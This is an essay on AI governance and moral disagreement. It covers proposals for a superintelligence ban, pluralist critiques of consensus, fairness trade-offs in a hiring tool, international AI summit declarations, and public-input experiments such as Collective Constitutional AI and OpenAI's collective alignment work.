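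Bentham's Bulldog responds to the complaint that handing power to AI systems would disenfranchise humanity by arguing that voters already hand power to representatives. But voters can remove their representatives at the next election. An AI system's willingness to change its mind would not give people the power to overrule it. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that a full handover would give AI systems control of the legal system, which would leave people with no court to turn to if the systems used that control badly.

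A month later, Dai (2026) started from similar worries about human morality and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks people are too flawed to safely build or oversee powerful AI, and that AI would not become safe just by sharing their values. He argues that people are bad at philosophy, do not realise how bad they are, and easily fall for flattery and plausible arguments. He therefore wants a "Long Self-Correction", in which humanity spends a long time trying to fix these flaws before it builds superintelligence, though he admits that this may fail.

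Bentham's Bulldog and Dai disagree most sharply over whether people can tell when an AI has become good at moral philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog suggests designing benchmarks and asking professional philosophers whether the AI is better than the best humans. If Dai is right, the philosophers might approve an AI that was merely persuasive. Bentham's Bulldog could fairly answer that the same weakness makes it dangerous to leave people in charge, but people who keep the final decision can still change their minds about an AI's advice. Until somebody finds a convincing test, MacAskill's older arrangement therefore seems safer, provided events move slowly enough for people to use it.

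Ord sees Dai's proposal and his own as parts of the same thing, though he isn't sure what it means to say that humans are bad at philosophy. He always imagined the long reflection coming before superintelligence, partly because humanity does not have to take the risk of building it. He would rather have narrower tools, such as Wikipedia and theorem provers.

### A ban with conditions for lifting it

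In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Asilomar conference, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that turns a similar idea into a demand. The signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in place at least until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

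This proposal is more practical than the long reflection in some ways. It concerns one technology, and it sets conditions, which might be met in ten years or never, rather than a number of years. It also wouldn't require people to agree on what a good future looks like. Scientists could be satisfied that superintelligence was controllable, and the public could support building it, before anyone had settled who should control it or for what purpose. Ord and MacAskill would presumably consider it too early to build superintelligence at that point.

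The statement does not define either condition or name anyone to judge whether it has been met. For scientific consensus, someone would have to choose which scientists count, and many of those who know most about the strongest AI systems work for companies that want to build superintelligence. The scientists would also need tests they trusted, and Anthropic has found it hard to tell whether even its existing models have crossed its danger thresholds. A credible procedure might have independent researchers publish the tests and the required results before anyone knows how a system will perform. They would also have to say how much dissent a "broad" consensus allows.

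Public support is easier to measure but harder to interpret. A majority might favour superintelligence in an ordinary poll after a year of advertising about cures for cancer. A deliberative poll would be better evidence, since opinions can change a great deal once people hear competing experts. It would also matter which countries the pollsters surveyed, because a majority of Americans cannot consent for people in Nigeria or Indonesia, who would face the same dangers.

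A sensible order would be to settle the scientific question, then consult representative groups in many countries once they have heard the findings and the dissenting scientists. Public support would then be closer to warranted trust, because people would be responding to evidence about safety.

Hanson's worry about vetoes applies to the thresholds for lifting the ban. If lifting it required the agreement of 95% of scientists and a majority in every country, a small minority could keep it in place forever, even if superintelligence had become safe and could save many lives. But with a threshold of 51% of scientists and one favourable global poll, a well-funded company might need only a temporary shift in opinion to get the ban lifted. Governments would probably find it easier to agree on a threshold now, while nobody knows whom it will favour, than after a company announces that it is ready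 to build superintelligence.

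## The case against making consensus the aim, and how deep agreement goes

Supporters of shared principles, citizens' assemblies and a conditional ban on superintelligence all hope that people will come to agree. Pluralists think these proposals rely too heavily on agreement. People have long lived together while disagreeing about God, property and punishment, with the help of courts, elections and habits of compromise. Pluralists think AI needs the same kind of institutions. They argue that a government that waits for people to agree on values will either wait forever or impose one group's values and call them shared.

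### Living together without agreeing

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) apply this view to AI in *Societal and technological progress*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information, free from bias and coercion, would end up with the same beliefs and values. They find this assumption in much thinking about AI safety.

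Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", relies on deep agreement among people. An AI would pursue what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. People's present disagreements would then be errors that an ideal process would correct.

Leibo and colleagues call the assumption an axiom because they suspect that people can drop it and keep the rest of their thinking about AI safety. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Mathematicians who replace that axiom get a different geometry, which is just as consistent and suits curved surfaces. Similarly, someone can work on AI safety while assuming that disagreement will last.

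Critics of making consensus the aim argue that many disagreements persist even when people have education, information and time to think. Christians believe that each person has a soul, and Buddhists deny it. In some cultures fairness means equal shares, while in others it means giving people what they need, what they have earned or what their rank entitles them to. People also differ over what counts as a good argument, since some rely on experiments and others on scripture or the wisdom of elders. Anyone who claims to have found the one rational answer can dismiss everyone who disagrees as irrational.

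This evidence is a good reason for anyone making decisions about AI in the next few years to plan for disagreement. It does not refute the axiom, which is about ideal conditions that nobody has observed. A believer can always reply that people have not yet had enough time.

Leibo and colleagues think societies hold together through conventions, norms and institutions. Drivers with different destinations follow the same traffic laws, and someone who loses a court case may accept the ruling because she accepts the procedure. Force, self-interest and habit also keep people in line. The question for AI developers then changes from how to align AI with human values to "How can we live together?" Leibo and colleagues answer it with four design principles:

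- Contextual grounding: an AI system should have information about where it is working and with whom.
- Community customisation: communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- Continual adaptation: systems should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval.
- Polycentric governance: users, app developers, platforms and regulators should each have some authority, so that no one centre decides everything.

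For example, two developers might build a technical support assistant and a comedy-writing assistant on the same underlying model. A mildly offensive joke might be acceptable from the comedy assistant but not from the support assistant. The company that made the model would keep basic safety limits on both, and each developer would adapt the rest. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that the first principle has a drawback: giving a system more information about its users' circumstances requires more of their personal data.

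On this view, trust does not require agreement on values. A rejected job applicant can trust an employer's appeal procedure even if she and the employer have very different ideas of a good life.

### What people would still have to share

If the managers of a firm want their hiring tool to favour men, community customisation would allow it unless the wider society forbids it, and a society that forbids it is imposing a principle on people who reject it. Leibo and colleagues accept that coexistence often depends on widely held procedural norms and on condemning extreme acts such as war crimes. They regard these norms as products of history rather than timeless truths, but people still have to share them.

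That brings them closer to Rawls than their language suggests, since he meant his overlapping consensus for people who would never share one morality. Their argument is therefore strong against asking an AI to discover the correct morality and against Ord's hope for a final answer about the best future, but much weaker against a short list of principles that people accept for different reasons.

The patchwork also works less well when harm spreads from one community to another. An AI system that helps someone release a dangerous virus affects communities that had no say in its norms. Leibo and colleagues recognise that such dangers require collective action, and describe two obstacles to it. People may refuse to start because they disagree about costs or doubt that others will join, and once a scheme is running, some may benefit without contributing. Leibo and colleagues want many centres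 of authority that monitor one another and punish those who do not contribute. This might work among companies in one country, but it is harder to see who would punish a powerful government.

Stability is also an incomplete measure of success. A society may be peaceful because its institutions treat people fairly, or because the people who lose from its rules are afraid to object.

### Mouffe: a declared consensus hides who lost

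The political theorist Chantal Mouffe, whom Leibo and colleagues cite, argues in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism?* (1999) that every consensus is a temporary result of power and leaves someone out. Somebody has to decide who takes part, which arguments count as reasonable and when the discussion ends. If the winners then describe the result as what reasonable people agree on, the losers seem unreasonable rather than like people who lost a political contest and might win the next one. Mouffe expects some of them to withdraw from politics and others to join movements that treat opponents as enemies.

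She wants democratic institutions to turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these require. She calls this "agonistic pluralism", from the Greek word for a contest.

The UNESCO negotiations illustrate her point. Someone who reads only the final *Recommendation* cannot tell which governments gave way, or on what. The rapporteur's report records some of these disputes, and other bodies could publish similar records. A citizens' assembly that forwards only widely supported proposals could also publish the rejected ones, with the votes and the minority's reasons.

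Mouffe's objection is more convincing against declaring a consensus than against looking for one. Majority votes leave losers too, and losers will wait for the next vote only if they accept the rules for holding it. The adversaries she describes already share those rules and two broad political values. She also gives a legislator little help in choosing between two versions of a hiring tool, because she writes about how opponents should treat each other.

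### Agreeing about what is in dispute

The political scientists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer replied to critics of consensus in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006). They argue that people who still disagree about a decision can agree about the disagreement itself, and they call this agreement "meta-consensus".

Such agreement can concern values, beliefs or options. An employer may care most about hiring qualified people and a campaigner about equal chances, but each can accept that the other's concern is legitimate. They may disagree about how a hiring tool will affect the workforce and still regard both predictions as credible. They may also prefer different options but agree on which ones are worth considering and how those options relate to one another.

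Agreement about options can make a vote more meaningful. Suppose a legislature has three parties of equal size and three options: ban hiring tools, allow them with a human check, or allow them freely. The parties rank the options as follows:

- Party 1: ban, human check, free use
- Party 2: human check, free use, ban
- Party 3: free use, ban, human check

Two of three parties prefer a ban to a human check, two prefer a human check to free use, and two prefer free use to a ban. Every option loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

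Now suppose discussion persuades the parties to see the options as points on a scale from most to least human control, and each party likes an option less the further it is from its favourite. Party 3 still wants free use most, but now ranks the human check second and a ban last. The human check then beats each of the other options two to one, so the order of the votes no longer matters, even though no party has changed its first choice.

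This answers part of Mouffe's objection, because the disagreement stays public and the losers keep their standing. But somebody still has to decide which values are legitimate and which options to list. If nobody lists "let the workforce choose the tool", the people who would have preferred it can't vote for it. Letting members add options late would reduce this problem but would cause some delay.

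Guidelines could meet Dryzek and Niemeyer's standard without settling every dispute. They would need to name the values that conflict and the acceptable ways of resolving the conflict. Most AI guidelines instead list principles that readers have to interpret.

### The same principle with different meanings

Jobin and colleagues compared what the guidelines in their collection meant by each principle, why it mattered, whom and what it applied to, and how to put it into practice. They found substantial differences on all four points:

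| Principle | How the guidelines differ |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Disclose source code, the use of data, the system's limitations, or who is responsible for it |
| Fairness | Remove bias, respect diversity, let people appeal, or share access to AI and its benefits |
| Responsibility | Hold developers, designers, institutions or a whole industry responsible |
| Doing good | Benefit customers, society, humanity or "all sentient creatures" |
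| Trust | Encourage the public to trust AI, or warn against trusting it too much |

Some guidelines recommended transparency to reduce harm, others to meet legal duties, win trust or support democracy. These reasons can lead to the same conduct for years and later to different conduct. A company that publishes its test results to win customers' trust has a reason to stop when the results are embarrassing, unlike a company that publishes them because it believes it owes the public an account of its conduct.

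The recommendations also varied with the kind of organisation that made them. Proposals for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profits, while technical solutions for transparency came mostly from private companies. Companies mentioned discrimination much less often than fairness or bias. The organisations also disagreed over whether an AI system could itself be accountable in the way a person is, or whether only humans could be.

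Principles can also conflict. Developers may need larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, while privacy requires giving people more control over their data. A rule to always avoid harm is incompatible with a rule to weigh risks against benefits. Jobin and colleagues found no clear answer to which principle should take priority or who should decide.

These differences do not prove that the writers disagreed deeply. Of the 84 documents, 24 addressed the issuing organisation's own members or staff, and a company writing for its engineers will naturally recommend technical tests. Two groups of writers might have settled their differences quickly if they had met. A better test of deep disagreement is a case in which two meanings of a principle require incompatible decisions, even when everyone knows all the facts.

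### Two meanings of fairness in one hiring tool

Suppose an employer uses a tool that recommends applicants for interview. In group A, 50% of applicants are qualified, and in group B, 20% are. The tool's precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is 0.8 in both groups, which means that 80% of the people it recommends are qualified. Its false negative rate (FNR), the share of qualified people it misses, is 20% in both groups. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the results are:

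| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Unqualified applicants | 500 | 800 |
| Qualified and recommended | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and recommended | 100 | 40 |
| Share of recommended people who are qualified | 80% | 80% |
| Share of qualified people missed | 20% | 20% |
| Share of unqualified people recommended | 20% | 5% |

The last row gives the false positive rate (FPR). It differs between the groups because of simple arithmetic. Let p be the share of applicants who are qualified. The tool recommends a fraction p × (1 − FNR) of all applicants correctly. With a precision of 0.8, one unqualified person is recommended for every four qualified ones, and in general the ratio is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Multiplying the two gives the unqualified people recommended as a fraction of all applicants, and dividing by 1 − p gives them as a fraction of the unqualified:

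FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this formula in 2017 in a study of tools that predict whether offenders will commit another crime.

The tool meets one accepted definition of fairness, because a recommendation is equally reliable whichever group the applicant belongs to, but it fails another, which requires that equally qualified people face the same chance of a mistake. An unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B. The applicant from group B can reasonably complain that others no better qualified than her get a chance to impress the employer.

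The employer could make the false positive rates equal, but only by giving up something else. If the tool recommended 20% of the unqualified people in group B and still missed 20% of the qualified ones, it would recommend 160 qualified and 160 unqualified people. Its precision for group B would fall to 50%, and managers might learn to discount its recommendations for that group. The employer could instead cut group A's false positive rate to 5% and keep the precision at 80%. The tool would then recommend 100 qualified and 25 unqualified people from group A, and miss the other 400 qualified people.

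Better engineering can shrink the conflict, but while the groups have different shares of qualified people, a useful tool can remove it only if it never recommends an unqualified person. Two people can therefore sign a guideline that requires fairness, understand the statistics perfectly and still want different tools.

But part of their dispute may be factual. If the employer judges qualification by past managers' ratings, and those managers underrated people from group B, the true share of qualified people in that group may be well above 20%. If it were 50%, the formula would no longer require the rates to differ. It makes sense to check how the employer measures qualification before concluding that people's ideas of fairness are irreconcilable.

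### Do people in different countries want different things from AI?

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Of these, 28.3% were about the United States, and only 10.4% compared several countries. Separate national surveys are hard to compare because researchers may ask different questions in different years.

People's attitudes also depend on what the AI is for. Research suggests that they tend to favour systems that assist human experts, for example in medical diagnosis, and to be more sceptical of systems that replace human judgement or threaten civil liberties. If people in one country think of hospitals when a pollster mentions AI, and people in another think of police cameras, their answers will differ even if they have the same values. Trust in national institutions has a similar effect, since someone may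 welcome AI in public services because their officials are more honest.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) is better known and examined values more directly. Edmond Awad and colleagues asked visitors to a website whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, and collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. People in most places preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. But the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and China than in one that included much of Latin America.

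This pattern fits a distinction that Leibo and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Michael Walzer. "Thin" morality covers general principles that people in many cultures recognise, such as avoiding harm, while "thick" morality covers the detailed duties and virtues of a particular community, such as how much respect the young owe the old. International agreement on AI is likely to be easier to reach on thin principles, but many practical disputes will be about thick morality.

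The experiment is weaker evidence that the differences are deep. Its participants chose to visit the website, so they did not represent their countries, and they answered quickly without hearing anyone else's reasons. Their answers don't show which differences would have remained after a weekend of deliberation. Surveys reveal even less about the largest decisions, since Biały and colleagues found that empirical studies of public attitudes almost never covered AI with general human-level abilities.

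### What governments signed and refused

Governments have produced several international declarations on AI since 2023. In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed on a declaration about AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain. The United States and China were among them, as James and Suleiman reported in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (2023).

The next day a smaller group made a more specific statement about safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries, the EU and ten technology companies, but not China. Because this was a separate session, China's absence does not show that it refused to take part, only that the wider group had not agreed on this further step.

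In Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to assess their models for severe risks, define intolerable levels of risk, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. By early 2026, several of them had still not published the safety frameworks they had promised, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, a review by the American think tank IAPS.

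The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration from the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, although China signed it. India's government later said the Paris summit had failed to reach consensus, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit*. That September the United Nations launched an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United States opposed, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. American officials rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control". Deccan Herald quoted that statement two months later, when India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI.

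The New Delhi summit of February 2026 attracted far more signatories. Its declaration was supported by 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations, but it contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Fortune (2026) also said the summit produced few binding commitments. IAPS noted that the declaration, unlike those from Bletchley and Seoul, did not mention frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The companies also made milder promises than before, agreeing to share anonymised information about how people use AI and to improve testing in different languages.

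The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs included a promise to build a shared understanding of AI "while respecting national sovereignty". IAPS found that governments at the summit meant different things by AI sovereignty. For India it meant developing its own AI, and for France it meant independence from concentrated technological power. For the American delegation it meant that countries should own and use the best technology, which in practice was American chips and models under local control. A country that bought all its AI from American companies could therefore count as sovereign under the American definition but not the French one.

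Governments divided further in the summer. The UN dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and much of the discussion concerned the gap between the AI superpowers and everyone else, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization headquartered in China. The United States was not one of them, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026).

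At the start of September a White House official said that Washington would press the G20 not to create new bodies to oversee AI, as Stan reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). The next day G20 ministers, including China's, issued a joint statement in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. They called on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies, wording they repeated in *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). They also affirmed that consumers would determine through free competition which AI models best met their needs. They used "trustworthy" many times in the statement without defining it.

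More governments signed as the texts required less of them. *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, in Arab News, describes the change from Paris to New Delhi as a widening split over whether great powers will accept shared rules at all. In the Chapel Hill statement, each government lets the others go their own way. This falls short of the agreement about disagreement that Dryzek and Niemeyer recommend, in which the parties recognise which values are in conflict and which options are acceptable. The ministers did neither. Their agreement is closer to a truce, which may be enough for decisions about AI in schools, where one country's choice has little effect on another's, but offers no protection against dangers that cross borders.

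### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain wants a more demanding agreement. In September 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, presented the country as an honest broker and said it would use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a global deal on AI (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI might be approaching a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction.

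He proposed a "Manchester Compact" built on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
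- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for uses such as science and medicine and kept away from people who would misuse it.

Britain plans to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from parliament for stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham's case for urgency rests partly on a warning from the government's AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

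Almost any government could accept the guardrails as they stand, because they leave the hardest choices open. AI that "does what people want" might obey its user, the company that made it or the government of the country where it runs, and these will sometimes want different things. Independent experts might have full access to a model and the power to delay its release, or they might only read a company's own reports. Developers might have one day or one month to report an incident. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards for discussion before G20 leaders meet in Miami, which may settle some of these questions. The number of governments that still support the compact afterwards will be better evidence of agreement than the number that welcome it now.

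The main principle is also less neutral than it sounds. If humans must "always" keep control, the handover that Bentham's Bulldog wants is ruled out, and even a gradual one could never be completed. There are good reasons for the rule while nobody can verify an AI system's values. But Mouffe would want governments to say openly that they have taken a side in a continuing argument, and perhaps to set a date for reviewing that choice.

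Burnham has to overcome American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek news site's account of reporting by Politico. But the American objection to new international bodies need not prevent an agreement. Each country could appoint its own independent experts and exchange their findings, which would fit the wording on sovereignty that the same governments accepted in Chapel Hill. This would be an incompletely theorised agreement, because governments could want early reports of incidents for different reasons, one to guard against cyberattacks and another to avoid losing control of AI.

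### How to recognise a deep disagreement

Leibo and colleagues distinguish disagreements that better information and discussion might resolve from those that arise from incompatible values. They also think people find it hard to tell which of their own rules are essential and which are local habits. Asking people how strongly they feel about a dispute is therefore not enough to show which kind it is.

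Deliberative polls provide some evidence of whether people disagree because they lack information or because their values differ. If people who disagree about AI hiring tools hear the same experts and then give similar answers, their disagreement came mostly from a lack of information. If they come to agree about what the tools do but still disagree about whether to use them, the disagreement is probably about values. Researchers would have to measure factual beliefs separately from policy preferences, because people may also keep disagreeing when they don't trust the same experts.

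It is easier to ask each person what would change her mind. Someone who opposes hiring tools because they make more mistakes than managers should accept one that makes fewer. Someone who thinks only a human should judge who is suited to a job will reject even a tool that makes no mistakes. People sometimes predict their own reactions badly, so it would be worth asking them again when the evidence arrives.

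Researchers can also remove the uncertainty from the question. They could show people the figures for groups A and B, tell them the figures are certain and complete, and ask which version of the tool the employer should use. Missing information about the tool could then not explain any difference in their answers. If people in several countries had time to hear one another's reasons and still chose differently, that would be strong evidence of a deep disagreement about fairness. The choice should also require people to give something up, since they can easily agree on words. In one experiment, agents agreed on statements but not on budgets.

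A disagreement can pass all these tests and still be about interests instead of values. An employer may prefer the tool that saves it the most money and describe this preference as a view about fairness. A government whose companies lead the world in AI has more to lose from strict international rules than other governments do. In such cases it helps to ask whether the parties would keep their positions if they changed places.

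The summit record suggests that a country's interests and changes of government strongly affect whether it signs. The United States signed at Bletchley, refused in Paris and signed again in New Delhi. Britain refused in Paris and is now asking others to sign. Both countries' leaders changed within three years, as did the texts, but their moral values can't have changed that much. The refusals are therefore poor evidence that Americans, Britons and Chinese people want incompatible things from AI. Researchers would learn more about what people want by having representative groups in each country deliberate on the same question with the same evidence.

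The right response depends on the kind of disagreement. Better information can help people who have misunderstood a hiring tool, and a bargain can compensate an employer who would lose money from a stricter one. If people understand the tool and have nothing to gain but still disagree about what is fair, a legislature can vote on which measure of fairness employers must use. It can also publish the minority's reasons and set a date when the losing side can reopen the question.

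## What public deliberation on AI has produced and who acted on it

Technology companies, universities and public bodies have asked ordinary people to deliberate or vote on how AI should behave. Participants wrote rules for chatbots, compared designs for AI agents and told a city where it should not put sensors. A few of their recommendations changed a product or an official guideline, but the recipients were always free to ignore them.

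### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

A model constitution is a document stating the values and behaviour that developers train an AI model to follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project wrote one from public input and trained a model on it. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) say they believe this was the first language model trained on principles supplied by the public.

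A survey company recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers turned away people unfamiliar with generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. This made the sample less representative, since AI also affects people who take no interest in it.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, and anyone who had voted on at least 30 could add more. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each.

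Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they thought irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of doing so. An AI agent with access to email could report it, so the proposal would raise a serious question today.

Polis then sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree, and multiplied the two probabilities to get a score for "group-aware consensus":

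Score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

The researchers accepted statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 different ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and is included. One with 95% support in one group and 60% in the other scores only 0.57 and is excluded, even if the first group is twice as large and 83% of all participants therefore support it.

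The formula protects the smaller of the two opinion groups but not a minority spread across both. If a tenth of each group has a disability and objects to a statement that everyone else supports, the statement still scores 0.81 and enters the constitution.

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They needed this form because Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, uses an AI model to compare two answers to a prompt and pick the one that better fits a principle. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers like the ones picked.

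### How the public's model differed from Anthropic's

The researchers trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's standard constitution, so any difference between the two models should come from the principles. The public's constitution and Anthropic's shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, clear answers and the needs of people with disabilities. It also mostly described good behaviour to aim for, while Anthropic's focused on bad behaviour to avoid.

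| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The ratings work like chess ratings and come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the better answer. The standard model's lead on harmlessness was barely statistically significant. A 22-point lead means raters would prefer the standard model about 53% of the time, so few users would notice the difference.

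The public's model showed less bias than the standard model in all nine categories of a social bias test, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. The test uses questions that lack the information needed for an answer to check whether a model relies on a stereotype.

However, its answers to opinion survey questions were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans in every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, than the standard model's. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, as a model instructed to be impartial might. But it was more willing to answer a question that evidence could settle. When the researchers asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists accept that the landing happened, while the standard model refused to answer.

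Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had still not investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. Participants also did not say what the model should do when two of their principles conflicted, so the training process determined this without their input.

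The experiment had one identifiable effect on a product. In March 2024 Anthropic added a principle about respect for disability rights to the constitution of its Claude 3 models and credited this research.

### Who wrote Claude's constitution in 2026

Anthropic did not repeat the process when it replaced the constitution in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five staff members as authors, along with "several Claude models" and other contributors. Anthropic says it asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that two of the 15 outside reviewers Anthropic thanked were Catholic clergymen.

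The older constitution was a list of separate principles. Anthropic now prefers long explanations because it thinks a model that understands the reasons for a rule will cope better with unforeseen situations. This makes the 2023 method harder to reuse, since people can vote on whether an AI should be respectful more easily than on a long document whose passages depend on each other. Anthropic could still give an assembly one hard question from the document, such as how far a business that deploys Claude may restrict what Claude tells customers, and then rewrite the relevant passage.

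Landemore complains that Anthropic had already shown public input works and lacked only the will to use it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, objects more broadly that the constitution ranks Anthropic above the businesses and people who use Claude, so that in the end "Anthropic decides". It adds that such a thorough document makes questions look settled when legislatures and the public should still be arguing about them.

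The first point correctly describes who holds power. The second is weaker, because a shorter document would have left the same decisions with Anthropic and made them harder to see. Anthropic argues that publishing the constitution lets people tell which of Claude's behaviours it intended. That helps critics, but they still can't change anything unless Anthropic agrees.

Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic also invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to an AI interviewer, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked what they wanted AI to do for them, whether it had helped so far, and what they feared. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that the largest group, 19%, mainly hoped to do better work. The most common worry was unreliable answers (27%), followed by jobs and the economy (22%) and loss of human autonomy (22%).

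The interviewees were volunteers who already used Claude, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears. Anthropic acknowledges that both may have made the answers more positive. The questions were about general hopes and fears rather than particular rules for Claude. Anthropic published the results in March 2026, two months after the constitution. It says such interviews help shape how it builds Claude, but the specific follow-up it has named is further research, including a study of whether Claude improves people's wellbeing over time.

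A poll that Anthropic published in June suggests that few Americans want AI companies alone to decide how AI is developed and used. Of the 51,993 respondents, 15% trusted AI companies to make these decisions, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Independent experts had the highest figure, at 43% (Anthropic, 2026).

### OpenAI: from ten grants to a survey in 19 countries

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments with democratic ways to decide what rules AI should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose ten teams, whose projects included video discussions, public audits of AI models, and new ways of voting.

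According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), one team, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines on how AI assistants should answer sensitive questions. Each guideline it developed with American participants, including one on vaccines, had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. But every session included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, and majority voting produced rules they strongly opposed.

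The teams also struggled to reach people with little internet access. Some found that participants they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and a team in the Philippines found that speech-recognition software had trouble with Tagalog and other local languages. Relying on such tools may over-represent the people who already benefit most from AI.

OpenAI responded to the grants by setting up a "Collective Alignment" team to incorporate public views into its models. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes early pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which informed some changes to the Model Spec, the company's document setting out how its models should behave.

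In August 2025 OpenAI published a larger test, *Collective alignment* (2025). The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, who could all read English. Each person saw between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and compared the two sets of rankings.

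People agreed with the AI ranker about 80% of the time. If OpenAI was counting pairs of answers, even a ranker that guessed would agree with people half the time. The ranker had also learned from data about human preferences, so it may have matched the participants partly because of that training rather than because they agreed with the Spec. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

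Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest as wrong in principle or impractical. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes included new guidance on political content. The reviewers had reason to be cautious, since people who rank single answers don't see what might happen if a million users asked for personalised political messages.

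But OpenAI also said that public input was less likely to change a rule the more authority the rule had in the Model Spec, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override all the others. The company has since continued the programme, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as one way of keeping people in control of how AI behaves.

### Meta's forums and the question of AI agents

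The exercises Meta has run with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab come closest to deliberation in the strict sense. According to Landemore, nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries met in small online groups in 2022 to discuss bullying on Meta's virtual-reality platform. Meta held a forum on generative AI with more than 1,000 people in 2023, and another in October 2024 on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions.

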